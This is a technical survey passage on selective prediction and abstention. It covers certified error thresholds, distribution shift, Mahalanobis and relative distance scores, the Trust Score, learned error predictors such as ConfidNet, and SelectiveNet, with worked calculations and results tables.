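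However, the published numbers do not support 99.9% confidence. The ResNet-50 threshold accepted 59.38% of the calibration half, or about 14,800 images, and 1.81% of these were errors. For those counts, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 2.3% with δ′ = 0.001/15, and about 2.2% without dividing by 15. The paper reports 2.00%, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence for a single threshold. The threshold worked on the test half, but certifying a 2% error rate with 99.9% confidence would have required a threshold that accepted fewer images.

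The method is valid for any score, even a random one, but a poor score leads to low coverage or a bound far from the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and treats variation in the output as uncertainty. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, counting only the top class, the error rate on accepted answers was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with dropout.

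### How many examples a certificate takes

The arithmetic is simplest when the accepted calibration examples contain no errors. The binomial sum then reduces to (1 − b)^n. To certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, n must satisfy

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

At n = 58 the left side is 0.0510, and at n = 59 it is 0.0485, so 59 error-free examples are enough. With one error, 93 examples are needed.

Testing many rules together makes the requirement for each rule stricter. With 315 rules and the same overall confidence, δ′ is 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. For 0.95^n to fall below that, a rule needs 171 error-free examples, or 220 examples with one error. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so testing 315 rules instead of one takes about three times as many examples.

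These are accepted examples, so the labelled set must be larger if the threshold rejects some of it. When labels are scarce, even one or two errors among a score's most confident answers can therefore prevent any threshold from being certified.

### ShiftGuard: five scores compared

Gogulapati tested this effect in *ShiftGuard* with a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The network classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly, which left 708 errors for the scores to detect. Two of the five scores were MSP and entropy. Another was the distance between an image's embedding and the centroid of the predicted class, meaning the average embedding of correctly classified images in that class. After rescaling each of the 512 numbers by its own mean and standard deviation, the distance is

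d = √( (1/512) · Σ (u_i − c_i)² )

where u is the rescaled embedding and c the centroid. The remaining two scores came from logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of an error from a weighted sum of signals. One used MSP and entropy, and the other used all three signals.

Gogulapati estimated the centroids on one set of 1,000 images, fitted the regressions on another, and kept a third set of 1,000 for certification. To study the effect of scarce labels, he set thresholds with the first 250, the first 500 and all 1,000 certification images. Each score had 21 candidate thresholds, fixed before he used any calibration labels. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three set sizes make 315 rules, and their bounds all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The table gives coverage on the test images for a 5% target.

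| Score | AUROC | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three signals | 0.881 | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Centroid distance | 0.822 | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |

With 250 calibration images, the rules based on MSP and entropy accepted 178 without an error. That is just above the minimum of 171 and gives a bound of 4.80%. A rule with one error would have needed to accept 220, and a rule with two errors could not have passed. No threshold on the distance, or on the combination of all three signals, passed.

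The difference was largest among the most confident answers. The 5,000 most trusted test images contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 34 with all three signals and 48 with distance alone. At 90% coverage, entropy and the three-signal score were almost equal, with 281 and 286 errors. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that the regression caused some of the extra errors. His reasoning is that MSP is close to 1 for most images, so small differences in it may be informative, and an added distance term can outweigh them.

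The certificates were conservative. The chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images with 15 errors, which gave a bound of 4.03%, but only 2.05% of the answers it accepted on the test set were wrong. The same counts would have given a bound of about 2.7% for a single threshold fixed in advance, so much of the gap comes from correcting for 315 rules tested together. An engineer who had already settled on one score and one set size would have only 21 rules to correct for, and 118 error-free examples would be enough. The study also used a 10% target, which is a weak test because the classifier's error rate is only 7.08% when it answers everything.

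This is good evidence that the centroid distance did not help this network. Adding it to MSP and entropy lowered AUROC by between 0.035 and 0.049, an interval estimated by resampling the test images 2,000 times. But the study trained one network once, on one dataset, so how much the result would vary between training runs is unknown. The study also included no shifted images, despite the name. The distance ignored correlations between the embedding's dimensions, and one that accounts for them, such as Mahalanobis distance, might have done better.

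### Guarantees for language models that abstain

The certificate needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each output, so it also works for language models. Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply it to question answering in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their score is semantic entropy, which is high when the model's ten answers to the same question differ in meaning. In their theorem, the user fixes K thresholds in advance, computes a bound for each at level δ/K, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

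They tested seven models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. With a target error rate of 5%, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 4.2%, but only 39% of CommonsenseQA questions, with an error rate of 4.1%. Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, did not reach a 5% certificate in any split.

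Dong and Shinnou also compared the Clopper-Pearson bound with Hoeffding's, which adds √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) to the observed error rate. Hoeffding's bound is easier to compute, but certifying a 5% error rate with 95% confidence takes 600 error-free examples instead of 59. On TriviaQA at the 5% target, Hoeffding's bound certified no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the Clopper-Pearson bound succeeded in every split for four of them.

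The theorem does not cover these experiments, however. Dong and Shinnou tried every calibration score as a threshold and used δ for each bound, not δ/K. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and needs no correction because it stops at the first failure. Their pseudocode instead continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, which makes a false pass more likely. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many thresholds without a correction, but explicitly claims no guarantee for the result. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction to a fixed list of thresholds.

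Other methods aim for a weaker guarantee, that the error rate meets the target on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular calibration set can still give a threshold that misses the target. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found that an earlier method of this kind can miss the target even on average. For a target α, that method adds 1 − α for each accepted error, subtracts α for each accepted right answer, and takes the most permissive threshold at which the total is low enough. The total goes up and down as the threshold moves, so it can be low enough by chance at a threshold that accepts too many errors. Wang and colleagues construct an exact example in which this happens even though calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Their method starts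 from a threshold with a safety margin and limits how far the search can go beyond it.

### Where the proof fails under distribution shift

The high-probability guarantees assume that the calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. To see where the proof uses this assumption, let P be the distribution of the calibration data and Q that of the data in use. For a threshold τ, let r_P(τ) and r_Q(τ) be the error rates among accepted inputs from P and Q. For a fixed list of thresholds, the proof runs as follows:

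1. Given n accepted calibration examples, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution with error probability r_P(τ).
2. The Clopper-Pearson bound U(τ) is therefore at least r_P(τ), except with probability δ′.
3. After the correction for multiple thresholds, this holds for every candidate threshold at once, except with probability δ. It therefore also holds for the chosen one.
4. The error rate in use is r_P(τ), so it is at most U(τ), which is at most the target.

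Steps 1 to 3 still hold under distribution shift because they concern only the calibration data. Step 4 fails because the error rate in use is r_Q(τ). Geifman and El-Yaniv do not need to write out step 4 because their proof has only one distribution.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the clear photographs it accepts and 20% of the dim ones. If a tenth of the accepted calibration images are dim, r_P is 2.9%, and with enough labels the threshold passes a 5% target. If half of the images accepted in use are dim, r_Q is 10.5%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of image have not changed. More calibration data from P would not help, because it would only bring the bound closer to 2.9%.

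Adding a term for the difference between the two distributions restores a guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds the risk on shifted data, at any fixed threshold, by the risk on calibration data plus the largest amount by which the shifted risk exceeds the calibration risk at any threshold. Bounding that excess requires labels from the new data or an assumption about how far the two distributions differ. Even results on standard benchmarks rely on such an assumption. Gogulapati calibrated on images from the CIFAR-10 training pool and tested on the official test set, and he notes that he could not verify from his experiments that the two have the same distribution.

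Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state in *SHIFT-JEV* that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. They instead measured how often certified thresholds failed. They set thresholds for language models that choose from a list of options, with a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, then tested them on nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each. With the highest option probability as the score, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests for Qwen3-0.6B and in 5 of 27 for the larger Qwen3-4B. With a learned score that also used the margin and the number of options, it exceeded 10% in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger.

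If some of the new data is labelled, a separate threshold can be certified on it, which makes P and Q the same again. Saeed and colleagues do this for each kind of data they have labels for, but small calibration sets limit the method. With 60 to 350 accepted examples, the bound on the error rate fell below 5% only if the observed rate was below about 2 to 3%. At a 5% target, most of their runs that used ordinary data alone found no threshold that passed, so the system abstained on every shifted input.

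## Mahalanobis distance in the features of an image classifier

Softmax confidence can be high even on unfamiliar inputs. A distance score measures how far an input's embedding is from the embeddings of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed Mahalanobis distance as such a score, and it is now a common baseline. The paper's main results concern unfamiliar and deliberately altered images, not the ordinary errors that matter most in selective prediction.

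### How the score works

The method needs no retraining. It runs the training images through a finished classifier and uses their embeddings to compute a mean μ_c for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ. The matrix records how widely embeddings spread around their class means in each direction, pooled over all classes. This amounts to fitting one Gaussian distribution per class, with a different centre for each but the same shape. For an embedding u, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

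D_c(u) = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ_c)

and the confidence score is minus the smallest of these distances.

The factor Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 4 and 1, and a class mean at (0, 0). The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both at Euclidean distance 4 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16, so the first point is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is four. If the dimensions are correlated, Σ⁻¹ makes the same adjustment along tilted axes.

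### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by a connection to the softmax. Let β_c be the share of inputs that belong to class c. If the embeddings of each class really follow Gaussians with the same covariance, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c proportional to

β_c · exp(−½ D_c(u))

Expanding the distance gives

D_c(u) = uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2 μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹u + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term uᵀΣ⁻¹u is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is a softmax over the logits

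z_c = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹u − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + ln β_c

These are linear in u, like the logits from a classifier's last layer, so Gaussians with equal covariance imply a softmax posterior. The converse does not hold, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the embeddings of a softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian. As support, they show that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as the softmax on three image datasets. This is evidence that the class means are well placed, but it is little evidence of the shape of the distributions.

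The two scores differ because Mahalanobis distance keeps the term that cancels in the derivation. This term grows as an embedding moves away from the data, which helps with unfamiliar inputs. It is a disadvantage for ordinary errors, because if the Gaussian model were exactly right, the softmax would give the true class probabilities, and by Chow's argument no other score could rank errors better than MSP. Distance can therefore improve on MSP only where the softmax probabilities are wrong.

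### The 2018 results

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes every pixel of the input slightly to bring the embedding closer to the nearest class mean. In their experiments, this helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The second computes the distance at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the results. They fit the weights by logistic regression on a validation set.

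One experiment used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The second column gives the share of house-number photographs that each score rejected when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, the strongest earlier method, combines MSP with temperature scaling and a similar change to the pixels.

| Score | House numbers rejected | AUROC, out-of-distribution detection |
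|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 87% | 0.97 |
| Distance at the last layer only | 55% | 0.94 |
| With the change to the pixels | 92% | 0.98 |
| With several layers | 91% | 0.98 |
| With both | 96% | 0.99 |

Plain distance was better than MSP but much worse than ODIN, so the refinements account for much of the final result. Lee and colleagues also gave the refinements an advantage by tuning them on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the same unfamiliar source they later tested on. Engineers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system will receive.

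To address this, Lee and colleagues also tuned the method on adversarial images, ordinary images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. This worked almost as well for the CIFAR-10 network. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, fell from 0.98 to 0.82. MSP scored 0.76, and ODIN, tuned the same way, scored 0.82.

Distance was also tested on detecting adversarial images, a task closer to error detection. Three of the four attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94% to below 0.4%, so it misclassified nearly every image they altered. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the classifier, distance had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier detector. These errors are unusual, though, because the attacks start from images the classifier mostly gets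 right and push them away from the normal data. The attacks were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to evade the detector.

### Why distance can miss ordinary errors

Take two equally common classes, A with its mean at (0, 0) and B with its mean at (4, 0), and keep the variances of 4 and 1. The classifier chooses the nearer mean, and its answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−½ |D_A − D_B|))

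| Embedding | D_A | D_B | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), midway between the means | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0), at the mean of A | 0 | 4 | 0.88 |
| (0, 4), to one side of A | 16 | 20 | 0.88 |
| (−8, 0), beyond A on the side away from B | 16 | 36 | 0.99995 |

The point midway between the classes is close to both means, so the distance score rates the prediction there as reliable, although it is no better than chance. The prediction at (−8, 0) is almost certainly right, but the score rates it as unreliable because the point is far from both means. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 4) raises the distance from 0 to 16 without changing the probability of an error.

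We can calculate the effect on the ranking from the Gaussian model. On the horizontal coordinate alone, distance to the nearest mean has an AUROC of 0.50 for error detection, which is no better than guessing, while MSP has 0.80. Distance does better when the classes overlap less. With B at (8, 0), the boundary is two standard deviations from each mean, and most errors lie near it. The AUROC is then 0.90 for distance and 0.96 for MSP.

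But image embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. With ten classes and equal covariances, at most nine directions can carry information about the class, and the rest add noise to the distance. If the example with B at (8, 0) has 511 more directions in which the classes do not differ, the AUROC for distance falls from 0.90 to about 0.52. MSP does not change, because those directions cancel out of it.

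Real embeddings are less extreme than those in this model. In *ShiftGuard*, misclassified photographs tended to lie further from the class means, but MSP ranked errors better than distance did.

Two kinds of uncertainty can cause a classifier's errors. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes, as at the midway point, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data nearby. A distance score is mainly meant to detect the epistemic kind. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Shelmanov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates the two separately, using the labels of training examples near an input in embedding space.

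### Relative distance for near shifts

Uninformative directions also interfere with out-of-distribution detection when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10, which are similar photographs of other classes. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the distances looked the same for both datasets, but those directions still contributed a large part of the total distance.

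They fixed this by fitting one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtracting the squared distance D_0 to that background distribution:

relative distance = min_c D_c(u) − D_0(u)

The two terms are almost equal in a direction where the classes do not differ, so they nearly cancel. The table gives the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection on five tasks. Three use networks trained from scratch, and two use existing networks, pretrained on large datasets, that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned.

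| Training data and unfamiliar data | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tested with CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, tested with CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DNA sequences | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100, tested with CIFAR-10 (fine-tuned) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| User requests to a software assistant (fine-tuned) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Relative distance clearly improves on plain distance in the networks trained from scratch, but it beats MSP by at most about 0.025 in any row of the table. Plain distance needed no such correction in the table's fine-tuned networks, and Ren and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. They also found that plain distance can get worse as a classifier improves. On the DNA task, its AUROC fell from 0.66 early in training to 0.53 at the end, while the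 classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

Relative distance should also suit error detection better, although Ren and colleagues did not test this. In the two-class example with B at (4, 0), the background distribution has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 8 and 1. The relative distance is −0.5 at both (0, 0) and (0, 4), so the sideways move no longer changes the score. The midway point now scores 1, which is higher, and so less trusted, than any point on the horizontal axis between it and (−6, 0). Points to the left of (−6, 0) score higher still, even though the classifier's answers there are safe. For example, (−8, 0) has a relative distance of 3.5.

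### Normalized features and nearest neighbours

Plain Mahalanobis distance also works much better on some networks than on others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to the length of the embeddings. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, the Gaussian model implies that all embeddings of a class have nearly the same length, but in several accurate networks the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. In SwinV2-B, one of these networks, short embeddings had small distances whether or not the image was familiar. This helps explain some odd failures, such as accepting a picture of a single colour, which produces little activity in the network and therefore a short embedding.

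To fix this, they divide every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. They tested this on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. Averaged over all networks, plain distance wrongly accepted 42.5% of the unfamiliar images, and the normalized version accepted 34.9%. Normalization lowered the rate for relative distance from 41.8% to 38.9%. MSP wrongly accepted 52.7%. Normalization helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were trained with a method that already produced embeddings of fairly constant length.

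A nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) also divides embeddings by their length, then measures the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example. The score can handle clusters of any shape, but it weights all directions equally, whereas Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread of the data in each direction. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 48.9% of unfamiliar images on average, more than even plain Mahalanobis distance, though it did better on some networks.

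*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again finds that plain Mahalanobis distance detects near shifts poorly, and proposes adjusting the covariance for each input.

### Do these detectors answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that such repairs can ever be enough. A distance score measures whether an embedding is far from the training embeddings, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC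 of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar images differ most. Measuring distance only along these directions raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but finding them required the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one dataset were often poor for another. Relative distance does not solve this problem, because the directions it emphasizes are chosen using the training data alone.

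Li and colleagues did not test error detection, but their examples are relevant to it. The classifier mislabelled every dog, and a selective system that relied on distance would have answered on most of them. Conversely, many ImageNet photographs show several objects, although the dataset accepts only one label. The classifier's uncertainty about these images is justified, but Li and colleagues count it as a false alarm because the images are in-distribution. For selective prediction, that uncertainty is useful if the classifier often picks the wrong object. They also point out that users often want a classifier to label noisy images or another hospital's scans correctly, not merely flag them as different.

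### Trust Score: comparing two distances

A distance score can be better suited to errors if it takes the predicted class into account. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, define the Trust Score as

distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, optionally after removing examples in sparse regions. A value below 1 is a warning that some other class is closer than the one the classifier chose.

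If we use the class means in place of training examples and put B at (4, 0), the Trust Score is 1 at the midway point and 12/8 = 1.5 at (−8, 0), so it ranks the safe answer above the ambiguous one. The ratio falls towards 1 for inputs very far from all classes, so a low score can also indicate an unfamiliar input.

Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score on real classification errors. On five small UCI benchmark datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, it identified both right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as they trained a handwritten-digit network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets, where they computed the distances in the networks' internal layers, the score brought little or no improvement. They describe the result on CIFAR-100, with a network that was 70% accurate, as essentially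 negative.

The theory behind the Trust Score shows that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so agreeing with it does not guarantee a correct answer. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) therefore combines an input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class with the classifier's own output probabilities.

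Few other studies of distance scores measure errors directly. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) does so for text, using transformers, the type of network that language models are built on.

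## Training a predictor of errors: question answering on unfamiliar text

Softmax confidence and embedding distance are fixed formulas that do not use the model's past mistakes. With a record of those mistakes, an engineer can train a second model to predict whether a new answer is wrong. In *ShiftGuard*, this barely helped on familiar photographs, where a regression on MSP and entropy ranked errors about as well as entropy alone. It can help more on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because two inputs with the same confidence can have different chances of being wrong. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied this case with text.

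### The experiment

The question-answering model reads a passage and a question and picks a span of the passage as its answer. The model is BERT, an early transformer, trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. It gives each possible span a probability, and MSP is the probability of the span it picks.

Five other collections supplied the unfamiliar text. NewsQA uses news articles, TriviaQA and SearchQA use web snippets, HotpotQA asks questions that require several facts, and Natural Questions has its own style of question. The model correctly answered 81% of the questions in SQuAD, 40% to 48% in four of the other collections, and 18% in SearchQA. Refusing every unfamiliar question would therefore discard many right answers.

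Each run used two of the five collections. One was a known second source, from which the developer had 2,000 labelled examples. The other was an unknown source that appeared only in the test, which mixed 4,000 questions from that source with 4,000 from SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the known and unknown sources.

They call their error predictor a calibrator, although they judge it mainly by how well it ranks answers. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, and it uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the question-answering model had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the second source, each labelled by whether the model's answer was right. They used another 400 from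 each source to tune its settings. The confidence score is the forest's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
| MSP, model also trained on the second source | 51.8% | 22.8% | 0.196 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.193 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second source | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
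| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

At 80% accuracy, the full calibrator increased the share of questions answered by 7.8 percentage points over MSP. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 of those points, so the shifted examples account for less than a third of the improvement. They were still more useful for training the calibrator than for training the question-answering model.

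### Why a little shifted data helps

When MSP was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar text, but a threshold on MSP treats both groups alike. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, MSP had about the same AURC as the calibrator. The problem arises when the two groups are mixed, because their confidences are on different scales.

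Examples from a second source let the forest learn which features go with the less reliable scale. Passage length was the most important feature after the softmax probabilities. Removing it lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing all the softmax probabilities lowered coverage to 24.6%. Kamath and colleagues explain that length is informative because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because typical lengths differ between sources. The second reason makes the feature fragile, since a new source might have passages about as long as Wikipedia's. TriviaQA and SearchQA were the most helpful second sources for each other, but no second source helped much with HotpotQA.

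The published shares of familiar and unfamiliar answers show that the extra coverage came from familiar questions, those from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, MSP accepted about 2,380 SQuAD questions and 1,480 unfamiliar ones out of 8,000, while the calibrator accepted about 3,030 and 1,450. The calibrator lowered confidence on unfamiliar questions relative to SQuAD questions, which allowed a threshold that accepted about 650 more SQuAD questions.

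Kamath and colleagues also trained an outlier detector with the same features, examples and type of model. They changed only the label, from whether the answer was right to whether the question came from SQuAD. Coverage at 80% accuracy dropped to 37.9%, well below that of plain MSP. This is unusually direct evidence that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors.

Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to the calibrator that needs no error labels. It averages the probability of the chosen span over 30 passes and reached 57.5% coverage, but it takes 30 times as much computation. A calibrator that used these averaged probabilities reached 60.0%. If the developer can get samples from the source the system will be used on, it is better to train the question-answering model on them and rank by MSP, which gave an AURC of 0.164, compared with 0.179 for a calibrator.

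Grading errors account for part of the remaining gap to a perfect ranking. Kamath and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong but had received high confidence from a calibrator trained on NewsQA. They found that 62 of them should have counted as right, because they were valid alternatives or slightly different spans.

### ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

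The random forest used a few features from outside the network. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) instead attached an error predictor, ConfidNet, to the network's own embedding. ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, which they call the true class probability, rather than directly predicting whether the classifier is right or wrong.

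The probability a model gives the true class separates right from wrong answers well. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the answer must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the answer must be wrong. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, a true class at 0.4 gives a right answer if the other two are at 0.35 and 0.25, but a wrong answer if one of them is at 0.45.

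Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate its probability. It passes the embedding through five more layers to produce a number ĉ(x) between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the squared error

(1/N) · Σ (ĉ(x_i) − p_{y_i}(x_i))²

where y_i is the true class of example i and p_{y_i}(x_i) is the probability the classifier gives it. The classifier stays frozen, so its answers do not change. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the layers that produce the embedding. The guarantees at 1/2 and 1/K apply only to the actual true class probability. An estimate of 0.6 guarantees nothing.

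A predictor trained with squared error learns the average of its target over similar inputs. With two classes, if m is the MSP and q is the true chance that the answer is right, that average is

q · m + (1 − q)(1 − m) = ½ + 2(m − ½)(q − ½)

In the earlier example, the misleading classifier was right on 70% of the inputs with an MSP of 0.9 and on 90% of those with an MSP of 0.7. Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet would give both groups a value of 0.66, so it could not distinguish them. A predictor trained on whether the classifier was right would learn 0.7 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, and so rank them correctly.

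Corbière and colleagues nevertheless found that the true class probability was a better training target than right-or-wrong labels, with an AUPR for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 of 0.499 compared with 0.480. They suggest that a graded target carries more information when there are few errors to learn from. Later experiments in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) showed no benefit from making ConfidNet deeper.

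| Dataset and classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR for errors, MSP | AUPR for errors, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| House numbers, small network | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| Street scenes labelled pixel by pixel | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 |

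ConfidNet beat MSP on every dataset, but AUROC rose by at most 0.007. The largest gain in AUPR was on the simplest task.

The shortage of errors also limits the choice of training data. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on the images it trained on. Held-out images can provide more, but setting aside a tenth of the data to train the error predictor lowered ConfidNet's AUPR on the digits from 0.57 to 0.33, because the held-out set was small and the classifier was also accurate on it. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 96% on training images and 66% on held-out ones, training the predictor on either set gave almost the same result. Kamath and colleagues had an easier problem, since their model got about a fifth of familiar questions wrong and more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

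### SelectiveNet: training for a set coverage

Geifman and El-Yaniv, who had proposed certified thresholds in 2017, trained the classifier and the reject option together in *SelectiveNet* (2019). The network has three outputs that share most of its layers. The first, f, predicts the class. The second, g, is a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if g is above 0.5. The third, h, also predicts the class but is used only during training.

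The user chooses a target coverage c. For a batch of m examples with losses ℓ_i and selection values g_i, the selective loss is

Σ ℓ_i g_i / Σ g_i + λ · max(0, c − (1/m) Σ g_i)²

The first term is the selective risk, computed with a gradual choice between answering and abstaining. The second penalizes the network for accepting too few inputs, because it could otherwise lower its risk by rejecting almost everything. The full objective is a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary loss of h.

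To see how g learns, write R for the first term. Its derivative with respect to a single g_i is

(ℓ_i − R) / Σ g_j

so lowering g_i reduces the selective risk whenever the loss on that example is above the current weighted average. The coverage penalty pushes every g_i up until the average reaches c. Together they teach the network to accept the examples with the lowest losses. They also affect the classifier, because f learns little from an example whose g_i is near zero. The third output prevents the shared layers from fitting only the easy examples, since h has to classify all of them.

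The penalty applies to the average of g, not the number of values above 0.5. If g were 0.6 for every input, the average would meet a target of 60%, but the system would answer every input. Reaching an exact coverage therefore requires setting a new threshold on fresh data, and changing the target requires retraining.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) groups SelectiveNet with Deep Gamblers, which instead adds an extra class to the softmax and uses its probability as the reject score. Both beat plain softmax confidence in published results on CIFAR-10. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collects figures showing that, at 90% coverage, the error rate among answers was 2.89% for MSP on an ordinary network, 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.19% for Deep Gamblers.

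### Softmax confidence on the same network

Those figures compare different networks as well as different scores. SelectiveNet could make fewer errors because g ranks answers better than MSP does, or because its unusual training produces a better classifier.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues separated the two explanations. They trained networks with the selective methods, then ignored the learned reject output and ranked the answers by the classifier's softmax scores. This gave better results at every coverage and on every dataset they tested, without extra computation. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a classifier that generalizes better. Adding a term to the training loss that lowers the entropy of the predictions improved the results further. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes their approach in its comparison.

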